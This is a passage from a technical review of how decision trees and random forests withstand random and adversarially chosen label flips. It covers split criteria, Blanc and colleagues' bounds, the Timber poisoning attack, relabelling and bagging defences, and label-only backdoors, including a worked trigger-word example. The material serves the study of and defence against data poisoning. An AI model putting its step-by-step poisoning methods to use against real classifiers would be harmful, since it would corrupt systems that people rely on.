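| 21 forests on separate data | 90.1 | 90.1 |
| One forest, at least 50 examples per leaf | 91.8 | 91.7 |

With 30% of the labels flipped, a single tree with large leaves does as well as an ordinary forest, and a forest with large leaves does slightly better than the partitioned ensemble of 21 forests. The two research groups used training sets of similar size, roughly 2,800 and 2,900 emails, but they split the data differently and only Anisetti and colleagues balanced the classes, so differences of a point or two mean little. Increasing the leaf size alone gave about the same protection as the partitioned ensemble, with a smaller loss of accuracy on clean data.

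None of these studies compares the negative exponential loss with a Gini tree that has a suitable minimum leaf size. Wilton and Ye tuned λ for each data set but gave the Gini and entropy trees no setting that could limit their growth. Their large gains at 40% noise, such as 39 points on Mushrooms, therefore measure the value of stopping early, and Gini trees would probably get a good part of that benefit if they were stopped early too. Ghosh and colleagues' report that three criteria performed alike once leaves were large supports this. An intermediate λ may still have an advantage on data such as Covertype, where a single minimum leaf size has to suit both simple and complicated regions, but this is untested.

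Depth limits and pruning have received less attention. No experiment here varies a depth limit or compares pruned with unpruned trees on the same noisy labels.

*Decomposing Observational Multiplicity in Decision Trees* (March 2026) provides a diagnostic that would help to tell these remedies apart. It separates two reasons a prediction might change if people labelled the data again: the labels in the same leaf could differ, or different splits could send the input to another leaf. Larger leaves mainly reduce the variation within leaves, while averaging many trees also reduces the effect of unstable splits.

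In the spam results, the single tree with leaves of 50 examples lost 5 points at 30% noise, while the forest lost almost none. A pure leaf of that size almost never loses its majority at this noise level, so much of the tree's loss probably came from changed splits, and some from leaves of mixed classes.

### Tuning on noisy labels, and errors that people really made

A method can look better than it is if its designers choose its settings using clean labels, which a user with noisy data would not have. Ghosh and colleagues put noise in their validation data as well, and Wilton and Ye chose λ on a noisy part of the training set. Anisetti and colleagues report all ensemble sizes instead of selecting one, and Khan and Abusaqer did no tuning. The main results therefore do not depend on clean validation labels. Someone using the ensemble of forests would still have to choose its size without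 clean test scores to show which size works best.

All four studies created their label errors artificially. Wilton and Ye's noise for data with several classes comes closest to human mistakes, because it confuses similar classes more often than dissimilar ones. Under this noise, single trees on the ten digits reached 52.0% accuracy with Gini and 74.8% with the negative exponential loss, while forests were nearly equal, at 96.2% with Gini and 95.9% with the loss. But every image of a given digit had the same chance of a wrong label, regardless of how legible it was.

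The human labels that Wei and colleagues collected for CIFAR-10 would allow a more realistic test than the artificial flips Wilton and Ye applied to the same images, but none of the studies described here trained trees on them. Errors in human labels depend on the image and can produce false gains, which larger leaves or more trees would not remove.

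## What theory says when the flips are chosen

The proof that symmetric noise preserves the ranking of splits by Gini gain works only if every group of examples has the same share of flipped labels, as Ghosh and colleagues stress. An attacker can break this condition by putting all the flips in one child, and then the noise terms no longer cancel in the gain.

### Seven flips at one node

The node discussed earlier has 1,000 examples, 300 of them positive. Split A puts 500 examples on the left, 50 of them positive, and split B puts 300 on the left, 3 of them positive. An attacker could relabel as positive seven negative examples that are on the left side of A and the right side of B. At least 153 negatives are in that position, because A has 450 negatives on its left and B has only 297.

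Each of these flips makes A's two children more alike and B's two children less alike.

| Labels | Positive share left and right of A | Gini gain of A | Positive share left and right of B | Gini gain of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 10.0%, 50.0% | 0.0800 | 1.0%, 42.4% | 0.0721 |
| Six chosen flips | 11.2%, 50.0% | 0.0753 | 1.0%, 43.3% | 0.0751 |
| Seven chosen flips | 11.4%, 50.0% | 0.0745 | 1.0%, 43.4% | 0.0756 |
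| 40% symmetric noise, unlimited data | 42.0%, 50.0% | 0.0032 | 40.2%, 48.5% | 0.0029 |

After the seventh flip, B scores better than A under Gini. If the three positives on B's left lie to the right of A, the attacker can do this with five flips, by relabelling those three as negative and two of the negatives as positive. Symmetric noise at 40% changes about 400 labels in a node of this size, but with unlimited data A would still score better.

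A larger node makes a wrong ranking less likely under random noise, but it doesn't increase the fraction of labels an attacker must flip to cause one. In a node with the same proportions and a million examples, the attacker needs about 6,100 flips, which is still 0.61% of the labels.

Entropy is no safer here. It ranks B first on the true labels, but if at least four negatives lie left of B and right of A, relabelling four of them puts A ahead by 0.152 bits to 0.150. B's high entropy gain comes from a nearly pure child, and a few flips are enough to make that child impure.

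Under misclassification impurity, a single flip can determine whether the node splits. Neither split has any gain on the true labels, so the node becomes a leaf. If the attacker relabels one negative example to the right of A as positive, that child has 251 positives and 249 negatives. Split A then has a gain of 0.002, and the node splits. This example is unusually fragile because positives and negatives are tied to the right of A before the flip. With 240 positives there instead of 250, the same change would take 11 flips.

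A changed split need not lower accuracy. If the tree stops after one split, it misclassifies 300 of the 1,000 examples whether it uses A or B. Under misclassification impurity, the single flip can even raise accuracy. Suppose the tree can also use the third test described earlier, which separates A's right child perfectly. Without the flip, the tree predicts "negative" everywhere and is 70% accurate. With the flip, it splits on A, then applies the third test, and reaches 95%. The number of changed splits is therefore a poor measure of the damage an attacker does.

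Part of the attacker's power comes from picking the examples. Diochnos analyses a weaker adversary, who chooses which labels to flip but only among examples selected at random. He shows that a learner that picks, from all its hypotheses, the one with the fewest training errors needs no more data against this adversary than under symmetric noise. His result assumes that one of the hypotheses is always right.

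Greedy splitting lacks that protection. Suppose an adversary can flip a random subset of just over 4% of the labels at the node, and flips only those on negatives left of A and right of B. Such negatives make up at least 15.3% of the node, so the adversary can flip the 0.61% of the node's labels needed to put B ahead. The same adversary could not change the majority vote in a large pure leaf, because it could flip far fewer than half of the labels there.

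### What a larger leaf buys

A pure leaf of 50 examples rarely loses its majority label under 30% symmetric noise. The probability is below 2% by the bound on leaf votes and about 0.1% by exact calculation. An attacker who relabels 26 of the 50 examples always changes the majority label.

The next table compares 30% symmetric noise with an attacker who can flip up to 6,000 labels, the average number flipped by the noise. The comparison assumes fixed splits and 20,000 training examples in pure leaves of equal size.

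| Examples per leaf | Flips needed to overturn one leaf | Examples in overturned leaves, random noise | Examples in overturned leaves, chosen flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 50 | 26 | 0.1% | 57.5% |
| 200 | 101 | below 0.0001% | 59% |

Choosing the flips brings no advantage when each leaf holds a single example. Larger leaves almost eliminate the damage from random noise, which flips about 15 labels in each leaf of 50 and seldom as many as 26. But they nearly double the damage an attacker can do, because 26 chosen flips change the prediction for all 50 examples. Overturning a leaf adds as many errors as its majority's lead, and the attacker has to flip just over half that many labels, so each flip causes about two errors.

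Larger leaves help against targeted attacks and against attackers who can flip only a few labels. An attacker with 25 flips cannot overturn a pure leaf of 50 examples. Changing one chosen prediction in such a leaf takes 26 flips, compared with one flip when the leaf holds a single example. Leaves with mixed classes give less protection. Six flips can overturn a leaf with 30 examples of one class and 20 of the other.

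These figures leave out the damage an attacker can do by changing the splits. A guarantee for the finished tree must cover both.

### A guarantee for greedy trees

Theorists usually study such attacks under a broader model called nasty noise, which Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz (2002) define in *PAC learning with nasty noise*. The examples first come independently from some distribution, with correct labels. The adversary then sees the whole sample, picks a fraction η of it and replaces those examples with any labelled examples it chooses. Adversarial label flips are the special case in which the adversary leaves the features unchanged.

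*Popular decision tree algorithms are provably noise tolerant*, by Blanc and colleagues, gives a guarantee for greedy trees under nasty noise. Their algorithm repeatedly chooses, from all candidate splits of all current leaves, the one with the largest gain weighted by leaf size, until the tree reaches a set number of leaves.

Any such guarantee needs some assumption that good splits exist. Blanc and colleagues assume that every node the candidate splits could create has a split h with

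|Cov(h, y)| ≥ γ · Var(y),

measured on uncorrupted data. Here h is 1 for examples sent right and 0 for the others, and y is 1 for positives and 0 for negatives. In plain terms, the share of positives that goes right differs from the share of negatives that goes right by at least γ. At the 1,000-example node, A sends 83% of the positives right and 36% of the negatives, so its advantage is 0.48. The advantage of B is 0.41.

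This is a version of the weak-learning assumption from the theory of boosting, which combines many slightly useful classifiers into an accurate one. It is milder than the usual version, which requires a useful split for every possible reweighting of the inputs, but it still rules out many datasets. On the checkerboard that Ghosh and colleagues used, no straight cut across the whole square has any advantage, so γ is zero. The assumption also fails if the classes overlap in a region where no further split can separate them.

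If the assumption holds and η is at most a constant times εγ, a tree with exp(O(1/(γ²ε²))) leaves has an error of at most ε on uncorrupted data. The notation O(…) hides a constant factor. The proof has five steps:

1. A split that covaries with the class has a sizeable gain. For Gini impurity scaled to a maximum of 1, the gain is at least 16 · Cov(h, y)². Split A has a covariance of 0.1 and a scaled gain of exactly 0.16.
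2. Corrupting a fraction of the examples in a leaf changes the covariance by at most twice that fraction and the variance by at most that fraction. The good split therefore keeps a covariance of at least γ · Var(y) minus three times the fraction.
3. The attacker can concentrate the corruption in a few leaves, but its weighted average over all leaves is at most 2η.
4. As long as the tree's error on the corrupted data is at least 12η/γ + ε, the average covariance left over is at least γε/2. In a tree with s leaves, some split then lowers the total impurity by at least 4γ²ε²/s.
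5. Summed over t steps, these reductions come to at least 4γ²ε² · ln t. The total impurity starts at 1 or less, so the process must end by the time t reaches exp(1/(4γ²ε²)).

At that point, the error on the corrupted data is below 12η/γ + ε, and the error on the true data is below

η + 12η/γ + ε.

In the argument, the corruption is a change in the distribution, so it also covers data that drift between training and use. Blanc and colleagues extend it to an attacker who sees the actual sample by using another of their results, which applies to learners that only compute averages over large samples. The number of examples required grows roughly as the fourth power of the number of leaves.

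The guarantee holds even if the attacker's flips make every split differ from the clean tree's, because a split with enough gain always remains available.

### How much corruption it allows

Suppose the error must be at most 10%, with half allotted to ε and half to the terms containing η. The formulas in the proof then give these limits.

| Advantage γ | Corruption allowed | Examples per 10,000 | Leaves that the proof requires |
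|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38% | 38 | about 10⁴³ |
| 0.5 | 0.20% | 20 | about 10¹⁷⁴ |
| 0.2 | 0.08% | 8 | about 10¹⁰⁸⁶ |
| 0.1 | 0.04% | 4 | about 10⁴³⁴³ |

Even with an advantage of 1, where a single split separates the classes perfectly, the proof requires an impossibly large number of leaves. Once η exceeds about 3.8%, the error bound is above 50% for every γ, which is no better than a coin toss. The theorem is useful for showing how the tolerable corruption depends on γ and ε, but it cannot guarantee the accuracy of any tree that people train in practice.

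An attacker who only flips labels leaves every example in its leaf, so the average corruption over the leaves is η instead of 2η. The 12 in the formula then becomes 6. With γ = 0.2, the allowance roughly doubles to 0.16%, or 16 labels in 10,000.

Blanc and colleagues prove that the assumption holds when the features are independent and binary, the true classifier is a tree with s leaves, and changing a feature from its low to its high value never changes the class from positive to negative. The advantage γ is then at least 1/log₂ s. A 64-leaf tree has γ ≥ 1/6, for which the formula allows 0.07% corruption at a target error of 10%.

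### Corruption that makes every feature look useless

Blanc and colleagues also prove that the dependence on γ and ε is nearly the best possible. For small enough γ, once η reaches a constant times γε · log(1/ε), there are data sets with d two-valued features that satisfy the assumption but on which the greedy algorithm may need about 2ᵈ leaves, up to a factor that depends only on γ, to reduce the error to ε.

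Their construction makes the relevant features appear uninformative. For instance, suppose there are 44 yes/no features in eleven groups of four, and an example is positive if all four answers in at least one group are "yes". About half of all examples are positive. Each feature agrees with the label 53.3% of the time, so each has a small gain at the root. The attacker replaces 6.2% of the data with examples in which all 44 features contradict the label. Agreement falls to exactly 50%, so every split at the root has zero gain.

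If the data also contain a thousand features unrelated to the class, all 1,044 features tie at zero. Splitting on an irrelevant feature leaves the tie in place in both children, so the algorithm can keep choosing irrelevant features until they run out, while its error stays near 50%. The theorem assumes that the algorithm breaks every tie in favor of an irrelevant feature. Random tie-breaking would pick one of the 44 useful features about 4% of the time at the root, which is better but still poor for a tree of ordinary size.

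For these data, the upper bound guarantees an error below 25% only if the corruption is at most 0.14%, whereas the attack uses 6.2%. So "nearly the best possible" describes how the bounds scale, and there is a wide range of noise rates where neither bound applies.

The attack also changes features, which makes it stronger than label flipping alone. By a calculation for this example, an attacker who could only flip labels would have to flip about 11% of them to bring the agreement of all 44 features down to 50%. The lower bound therefore doesn't show how much label flipping a greedy tree can withstand.

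### Whether the theory favours an impurity

The upper bound in the 2022 paper applies only to impurities whose second derivative is bounded away from zero. The appendix states this condition, but the abstract refers to all impurity-based algorithms. Gini and entropy both meet the condition. The guarantee also covers the twoing rule, because it ranks two-class splits as Gini does.

Misclassification impurity consists of two straight lines, so its second derivative is zero and the upper bound does not apply. Step 1 is also false for this impurity, even on clean data, because Split A has an advantage of 0.48 but no misclassification gain. The conservative losses in *Robust Loss Functions for Training Decision Trees with Noisy Labels* all lead to misclassification impurity, so the guarantee does not cover them either. It also does not cover the negative exponential loss for any λ above zero,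 because that loss gives misclassification impurity when one class is rare enough.

| Criterion | Ranking unchanged by symmetric noise, with unlimited data | Upper bound applies under nasty noise |
|---|---|---|
| Gini gain and twoing rule | Yes | Yes |
| Entropy gain | Not always | Yes |
| Misclassification gain | Yes | No |

The bound gives no reason to choose between Gini and entropy, since the term 12η/γ is the same for both. Only the number of leaves differs, because the exponent in its formula is about 1.4 times as large for entropy. The lower bound applies to every impurity, including misclassification impurity, because both children of every split in the construction have the same class shares as their parent.

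The theorem gives no reason to expect misclassification impurity's good results under heavy random noise to hold when an attacker chooses the flips. But this doesn't prove that misclassification impurity is more vulnerable to an attacker. It may do well on particular data, and early stopping may limit what some attacks achieve.

### The limit for any learner

Some damage is unavoidable, whatever the learning algorithm. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 training emails are identical and that an attacker may flip 50 labels, a budget of 5%. Whether the identical emails are truly spam or truly legitimate, the attacker can flip half of their labels, leaving 50 marked spam and 50 marked legitimate. The training data are the same in both cases, so a classifier that always gives the same answer for that email must be wrong in one of them. Its error is then 10%, twice the budget.

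Blanc (2026) explains in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* that Bshouty and colleagues used this argument to prove that no deterministic classifier can guarantee an error below 2η. The adversary only needs to flip labels, and the resulting error can be twice the fraction flipped, as when it overturns a large leaf.

Given enough data, a learner can also reach an error of about 2η by finding the classifier with the fewest training errors. The true classifier disagrees with at most a fraction η of the corrupted sample, so the one with the fewest errors does too. The two therefore differ on at most a fraction 2η of the original examples. This argument doesn't use γ or any other assumption about good splits.

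*Learning Stochastic Decision Trees* (Blanc, Lange and Tan, 2021) turns the idea into an algorithm for trees. The algorithm tries every feature at the root, finds the best subtree on each side by the same method, and keeps the tree with the fewest training errors. For two-valued features and uniformly distributed inputs, its error under nasty noise exceeds the best possible by at most 2η + ε. At 1% corruption with γ = 0.2, this bound is 2% plus ε, compared with 61% plus ε for greedy trees.

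However, the search takes time that grows as (2n)ᵈ for n features and depth d. With 50 features, a tree of depth 3 involves about a million combinations, and one of depth 10 about 10²⁰. Greedy growth avoids this search by ranking splits one at a time, which introduces the factor 1/γ in its guarantee.

### Later results

Blanc's 2026 paper shows that learners can do better than 2η if their predictions can be randomized. In the example with identical emails, a classifier that tosses a coin is wrong on half of them in either case, so its error is 5% instead of 10%. The table gives the best guarantees any learner can reach, up to an arbitrarily small ε, with values for η = 5% in brackets.

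| What the adversary can do | Deterministic predictions | Random predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Replace examples that chance selects | η/(1 − η) (5.3%) | half of that (2.6%) |
| Replace examples of its own choice (nasty noise) | 2η (10%) | 3η/2 (7.5%), or η (5%) if the learner knows the distribution of the inputs |
| Flip labels of its own choice | 2η (10%) | η (5%) |

The 2η limit depends on a single input that makes up a large share of the data. Blanc notes that without such inputs, a learner can turn random predictions into fixed ones with about the same error. For continuous features that rarely repeat, the error may therefore be able to fall below 2η. His learners take majority votes of several classifiers, as random forests do, but they choose the members by repeatedly solving the fewest-errors problem, so the results give no guarantee for ordinary forests.

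*Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines whether an adversary that can replace examples completely is stronger if it also chooses which ones to replace. The choice makes almost no difference for efficient learners that must work on any input distribution. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, though, the gap in tolerable noise can be arbitrarily large for learners designed for one known distribution.

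None of this improves the 2022 bounds for greedy trees, and no better ones seem to have appeared since. Blanc and colleagues left open whether similar guarantees hold for random forests and boosted trees, and whether a modified splitting algorithm could avoid their lower bound.

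## Experiments in which an attacker chooses the labels

The bounds for chosen flips are too loose to predict what would happen to a real tree, so researchers have attacked real trees. A training set of 1,000 examples contains about 2.6 × 10²³ groups of ten, too many to try, so they need a method of searching for damaging flips. Each experiment therefore shows how much harm one search method can do, and a better method might do more.

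### Why gradients are no help

For many other models, an attacker can use calculus to narrow the search for the most damaging flips. According to *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* (2025), Xiao and colleagues wrote this search as a bilevel problem for support vector machines in 2012. The outer problem is to choose the flips that make the trained model worst, and the inner problem is to train the model on the flipped labels. If the trained model responds smoothly to changes in its training data, the attacker can use derivatives to find the labels that matter most. *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (2025) applies a related idea to models that learn in many small gradient steps. The attacker flips labels to turn the combined gradient away from the direction it would take with the original labels. Changing 5% of the labels was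 enough to reduce accuracy or make training unstable.

The derivative of a tree's predictions with respect to a training label is no use to an attacker, because it is zero except where the predictions jump. Suppose an attacker could change one email's label gradually from "spam" to "legitimate", first to 90% spam, then to 80%. The gains would shift slightly, but the splits and the votes would usually stay the same. At some point another split might overtake the best one, and a whole part of the tree would change at once. The attacker can still choose flips that harm a different kind of model, which may also harm the tree, or regrow the tree to see what each flip does.

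### How Timber finds damaging flips

Timber, an attack that Calzavara and colleagues published in 2024 and revised in March 2025, regrows the tree. They describe it as the first attack designed specifically for decision trees. The attacker knows the training data, the algorithm and its settings, and wants to lower overall accuracy, which makes Timber an availability attack.

The experiments start from a greedy search. The attacker flips one label, grows a new tree, measures its accuracy and restores the label. After trying every example this way, the attacker keeps the flip that lowered accuracy most, then starts the next round. If no flip lowers accuracy, the attacker keeps the one that raises it least, since it may make better flips possible later. With 5,000 examples and a budget of 500 flips, this can require growing 2.5 million trees.

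Timber finds the same flips with less computation, because one flip usually leaves most of the tree unchanged. The gain of a split depends only on the number of positives and negatives on each side, so a single flip can change it in at most four ways. For example, a split with four positives and one negative on the left, and two positives and four negatives on the right, has an entropy gain of 0.16 bits. Relabelling a positive on the left lowers the gain to 0.05, and relabelling the negative there raises it to 0.44. Relabelling a positive on the right raises it to 0.31, and relabelling a negative there lowers it to 0.07.

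Timber computes these values for every candidate split at a node while it grows the tree, and uses them to check whether flipping a given example's label would let another split overtake the chosen one. If not, the example is stable at that node. To test a flip, Timber follows the example down from the root to the first node where it is not stable, and regrows only that node's subtree. In an illustration with 1,000 training examples, the flipped example is stable at the root but not at the root's left child, so Timber regrows a subtree of 400 examples.

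A quicker version ends each round at the first flip that lowers accuracy at all. It tries the examples with the smallest subtrees first.

How much time Timber saves depends on the data. On Spambase, the full search took 3 hours and 7 minutes with Timber and almost 7 hours without it, and the quicker version took 15 minutes with Timber and 72 without it. On Musk2, a data set of molecules, the plain greedy search did not finish within ten hours, while Timber took 1 hour and 41 minutes. Timber saved little time on Wine because most flips there affected a node that held more than half of the data. On the smallest data set, Timber took 203 seconds and the plain search took 158, because Timber's bookkeeping took more time than it saved.

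For a random forest, Timber regrows the affected subtree in every tree and measures the accuracy of the whole forest. This method does not extend easily to gradient boosting, because a flip that changes an early tree also changes the targets for all later trees.

### What a tenth of the labels can do

Calzavara and colleagues attacked forests on four two-class data sets, using 80% of each for training. They varied the attacker's limit from 1% to 10% of the training labels, and regard 10% as the most a realistic attacker could change. The attacker relabels only positive examples, as a spammer would to make spam pass as legitimate.

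The next table gives the results at 10%. F1 combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of actual positives that the forest finds.

| Data set (examples) | Positives in the data | Positives relabelled | F1, clean | F1, Timber | F1, quicker version | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, Timber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk2 (6,598) | 15% | 67% | 0.88 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
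| Wine (6,497) | 25% | 40% | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Spambase (4,601) | 39% | 26% | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| Breast Cancer (569) | 63% | 16% | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.71 |

The second and third columns need some arithmetic because Calzavara and colleagues give the class proportions without saying which class is positive, though this can be inferred from the scores. On Breast Cancer, an F1 of 0.83 with an accuracy of 0.81 requires more correctly identified positives than the smaller class contains, so the positive class must be the larger. On the other three datasets, the clean scores are consistent only with the smaller class being positive.

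Musk2 has the largest drop in F1 and the smallest drop in accuracy, both because of its class balance. About 790 of the 5,278 training molecules are musks, and the attacker relabels 528 of them. The forest trained on these labels finds only about a quarter of the musks in the test set. Its accuracy is still 88%, but a classifier that never predicted "musk" would get 85%.

On Musk2, the quicker version did more damage than the full search. This can happen because a greedy search takes the best flip at each step and may miss a better combination of flips. An attacker with the same budget could do more damage than any of these figures show.

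### How much comes from choosing the flips

The attacker relabelled two thirds of the musks, which raises the question of whether random flips would have done as much damage. Calzavara and colleagues tried random flips but left them out because they performed poorly at these budgets. They give no figures and don't say whether the random flips were confined to the positive class (the musks). Random noise of 10% would do little harm to most forests if it were spread over both classes, but it would be far more serious if it were confined to the musks.

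A rough estimate can replace the missing comparison. Suppose that the classes separate perfectly and that each prediction copies the label of one similar training example. If a fraction α of the training positives is mislabeled, the forest has recall 1 − α and precision 1 on the test set, so its F1 is 2(1 − α)/(2 − α).

| Data set | Estimated F1 with random flips in the positive class | F1 with Timber |
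|---|---|---|
| Musk2 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Wine | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Spambase | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Breast Cancer | 0.91 | 0.72 |

Voting over several labels would move these estimates in different directions. On Wine, Spambase and Breast Cancer, most positives keep their correct label, so voting would correct some of the random errors and widen the gap to Timber. On Musk2, most positives are mislabelled, so voting would mislabel even more of them. A majority of seven independent labels would identify only 17% of the musks, for an F1 of about 0.30, below Timber's. The Musk2 result is therefore poor evidence that choosing the flips matters. The Breast Cancer result is much better evidence, since the attacker relabelled only 16% of the positives there.

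Two simple attacks that don't use the tree support this reading. One scores examples by an entropy measure, and the other divides the data into two clusters and selects examples by distance. Both finish within seconds, and Timber's two versions beat them on every data set. But on Musk2 the entropy attack lowered F1 to 0.49, close to the estimate for random flips.

In experiments by Anisetti and colleagues on Spambase, randomly flipping 20% of the labels lowered a forest's accuracy by about 6 points. Timber lowered accuracy by 13 points with half as many flips. The forests and the class balance differed between the two studies, so the comparison is inexact, but chosen flips were clearly more harmful.

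The measured damage also depends on which data the attacker used to choose the flips. Calzavara and colleagues do not say which data they used, but they define accuracy as accuracy on the test set, which suggests that the search used the same test examples as the reported results. If so, the attacker could pick flips that happened to hurt those examples, and new data would show less damage. The Breast Cancer test set has only 114 examples, and each round of the search compares hundreds of flips. On this dataset, flipping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by 25 points, or about 2.5 errors per flip, compared with about two from overturning large pure leaves. The excess may come from changed splits, from a search fitted to the test set, or from both. An attack that chose its flips using one sample and reported the damage on another would distinguish between these explanations.

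The forests were small. Calzavara and colleagues tuned the number of trees between 2 and 15 and the depth between 2 and 25, and chose 7 trees for Musk2 and 14 or 15 for the other datasets. They grew every tree on the full training set, without resampling, so each flipped label was in every tree's training data. They did not tune minimum leaf size. A forest of 100 resampled trees with at least 50 examples per leaf would probably be harder to attack with a small budget, but none of the experiments described here ran Timber against such a forest.

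The theory gives no useful guarantee at the upper end of these budgets. When an attacker changes 10% of the labels and no features, the error bound of Blanc and colleagues is at least 70%. When the attacker changes 1%, the bound is below 50% if every node has a split with an advantage γ above 0.12. Never predicting "musk" gives an error of 15%, and γ would have to exceed 0.43 for the bound to be lower than that. The bound does not cover forests.

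### Relabelling and bagging as defences

Calzavara and colleagues then tested two general defences. Nearest-neighbour relabelling finds the 4, 8 or 12 training examples most similar to each example and, if a large enough share of them have the same label, gives the example that label. Bagging trains between 5 and 40 classifiers, each on 2.5% to 20% of the examples, and combines their predictions by voting. The table shows F1 after attacks on 10% of the labels.

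| Data set | Clean | Timber, no defence | Timber, relabelling | Timber, bagging | Quicker version, no defence | Quicker version, relabelling | Quicker version, bagging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk2 | 0.88 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Wine | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Spambase | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Breast Cancer | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

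Calzavara and colleagues conclude that the defences help but do not stop the attacks. With the defences in place, the average loss in F1 was still 0.16 to 0.17, much of it due to Musk2. On the other three data sets, relabelling recovered just over half of the lost F1 and bagging almost two thirds. On Musk2, relabelling recovered between a third and two fifths, and bagging only about a quarter.

About two thirds of the musks in Musk2 have the wrong label, which limits both defences. A mislabelled musk's neighbours are mostly mislabelled musks too, so their labels often match the wrong one. Bagging gives each classifier a different subset, but the proportion of mislabelled musks is about the same in every subset. In Breast Cancer, by contrast, the classes are so distinct that a tree with a single split reaches an F1 of 0.95, and both defences restore nearly all the lost performance.

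The test favoured the defender in two ways. Calzavara and colleagues chose each defence's settings by its F1 score on a validation set, to show it at its best, and a defender with doubtful labels might choose worse ones. They also computed the flips against the undefended forest. An attacker who knew about the relabelling could flip whole groups of neighbouring points, so that each wrong label matched those around it.

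### Other attacks with chosen flips

*Security Evaluation of Classical Machine Learning Models* (2026), an unreviewed preprint, compares random label flips with flips chosen using a substitute model. The attacker trains the substitute, finds the examples it classifies most confidently, and gives them wrong labels. The preprint calls this attack "targeted" but measures only overall accuracy. The attacked models include forests of 100 trees with a maximum depth of 10, trained on up to 15,000 examples.

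Randomly flipping 10% of the labels lowered these forests' accuracy by 0.21% on the image sets MNIST and CIFAR-10. Confidence-based flips lowered it by 13.68% on AG News, a collection of news items in four topics. This contrast exaggerates the effect of choosing which labels to flip, because the data differ too. Linear models lost about 8% on AG News even under random flips, so classifying news topics may be more sensitive to wrong labels than classifying these images. Each result is an average over three runs.

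The attack is still of interest because it needs no access to the forest. A confidently classified example usually lies deep inside its class, where a flip puts a wrong label among many correct ones. Timber looks for flips that damage a particular tree, and these may involve quite different examples. No experiment described here compares the two methods on the same forest.

Fashoto, Olamijuwon and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Backdoor and Label-Flipping Attacks*, tested random forests and two boosting methods, AdaBoost and XGBoost, on credit-card fraud. They poisoned 5% of the fraudulent and 15% of the honest training payments with random flips, strategic flips or a backdoor. Strategic flips did the most damage. AdaBoost was the most affected, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.62 (a perfect classifier scores 1). This weakness is plausible because AdaBoost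 gives more weight to examples that earlier trees got wrong, including mislabelled ones.

Frauds are rare in the fraud data, so Fashoto and colleagues balanced the classes with SMOTE, which creates artificial examples between real ones of the rare class. If an honest payment is labeled "fraud" before this step, SMOTE can create more mislabeled examples from it. This complicates the comparison, because the damage then depends on whether labels are flipped before or after balancing, as well as on which labels are flipped.

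In *Mitigating Label Flipping Attacks in Malicious URL Detectors Using Ensemble Trees*, Nowroozi, Jadalla and colleagues (2024) describe a backdoor attack on forests, but they flip between 2% and 5% of the labels at random instead of choosing which to flip. Each of their six data sets has 1,000 web addresses. They report success rates between 50% and 65%, measured against flipped test labels. These rates do not rise with the number of flips, and any classifier would get about half right on labels assigned by chance.

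The forests' training scores suggest that the flips hardly affected them. With 16 of 790 training labels flipped, three of the six forests agreed with 97.97% of the labels. A forest that classified all 790 addresses correctly would get exactly this score, because it would disagree with only the 16 flipped labels.

### Backdoors planted through labels alone

A backdoor makes a model give an answer the attacker chose whenever an input contains a certain trigger, while other inputs get normal predictions. Khan and Abusaqer's white-square backdoor lowered forests' accuracy on inputs without the trigger by at most 0.7 points, but the attack changed features as well as labels.

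Neural networks can acquire a backdoor from labels alone. Dey and Islam (2026) reproduce an attack called FLIP in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, a preprint on defences. The attacker first trains "expert" networks on images that contain the trigger and records how their parameters change during training. The attacker then searches for labels for the original images that would make a new network's parameters change in the same way, and flips the labels for which the search most strongly favours a change. Relabelling 1,500 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images (3%) makes the network classify 99.7% of triggered images from one class as another, and lowers ordinary accuracy by about three percentage points.

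Dey and Islam reproduced the published result when the trigger was a faint wave pattern over the whole image, but with a small patch in the corner they got a success rate of 32.4% instead of the published 99.9%.

FLIP cannot attack a tree directly, because a tree has no parameters that change gradually during training. A tree also cannot split on a trigger that no training example contains, so an attacker who controls only the labels would have to use a trigger already in the data, such as a rare word.

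Suppose a tree has a node with 1,000 training emails, all of them spam, and 20 of them contain the word "marzipan". The attacker relabels those 20 as legitimate. A split on that word now separates the labels perfectly, so no other split has a larger gain. The attacker can then add "marzipan" to new spam that reaches the node, and the tree will classify it as legitimate. If the full training set has 10,000 emails, the attacker has changed 0.2% of the labels, and accuracy on ordinary email hardly changes because the word is rare.

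It is not yet known whether such an attack works against real forests. Each node considers only some of the features, so many trees might never test for the word, and those trees could outvote the rest. Calzavara and colleagues note that attacks on the integrity of tree ensembles have received little study and list them as future work.

### Noise-robust criteria under attack

None of these studies reports an attack with chosen label flips on trees grown with credal criteria, misclassification impurity or the negative exponential loss. Calzavara and colleagues describe Timber for entropy and say it would carry over to measures such as Gini with little effort. It should carry over to the noise-robust criteria too, since they also depend only on class counts. Until someone tests such an attack, we can only judge what an attacker could do by how each criterion works.

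Credal criteria should reduce the effect of isolated flips in small nodes. For example, a node might contain 20 truly negative examples, ordered by a single feature, with one relabelled as positive. If the relabelled example is tenth, cutting the node in half has an entropy gain of 0.052 bits, so an ordinary tree keeps splitting until it isolates the wrong label. With s = 1, the imprecise gain of that cut is −0.108 bits, and no other cut has a positive gain either. But if the relabelled example is last, cutting it off has an imprecise gain of 0.132 bits, and the credal tree makes the split. Random flips occur in the middle more often than at the end, but an attacker can choose the end. With many features, most examples in a small node are near the end of the order for at least one feature. In large nodes, the credal criterion gives no more protection than entropy.

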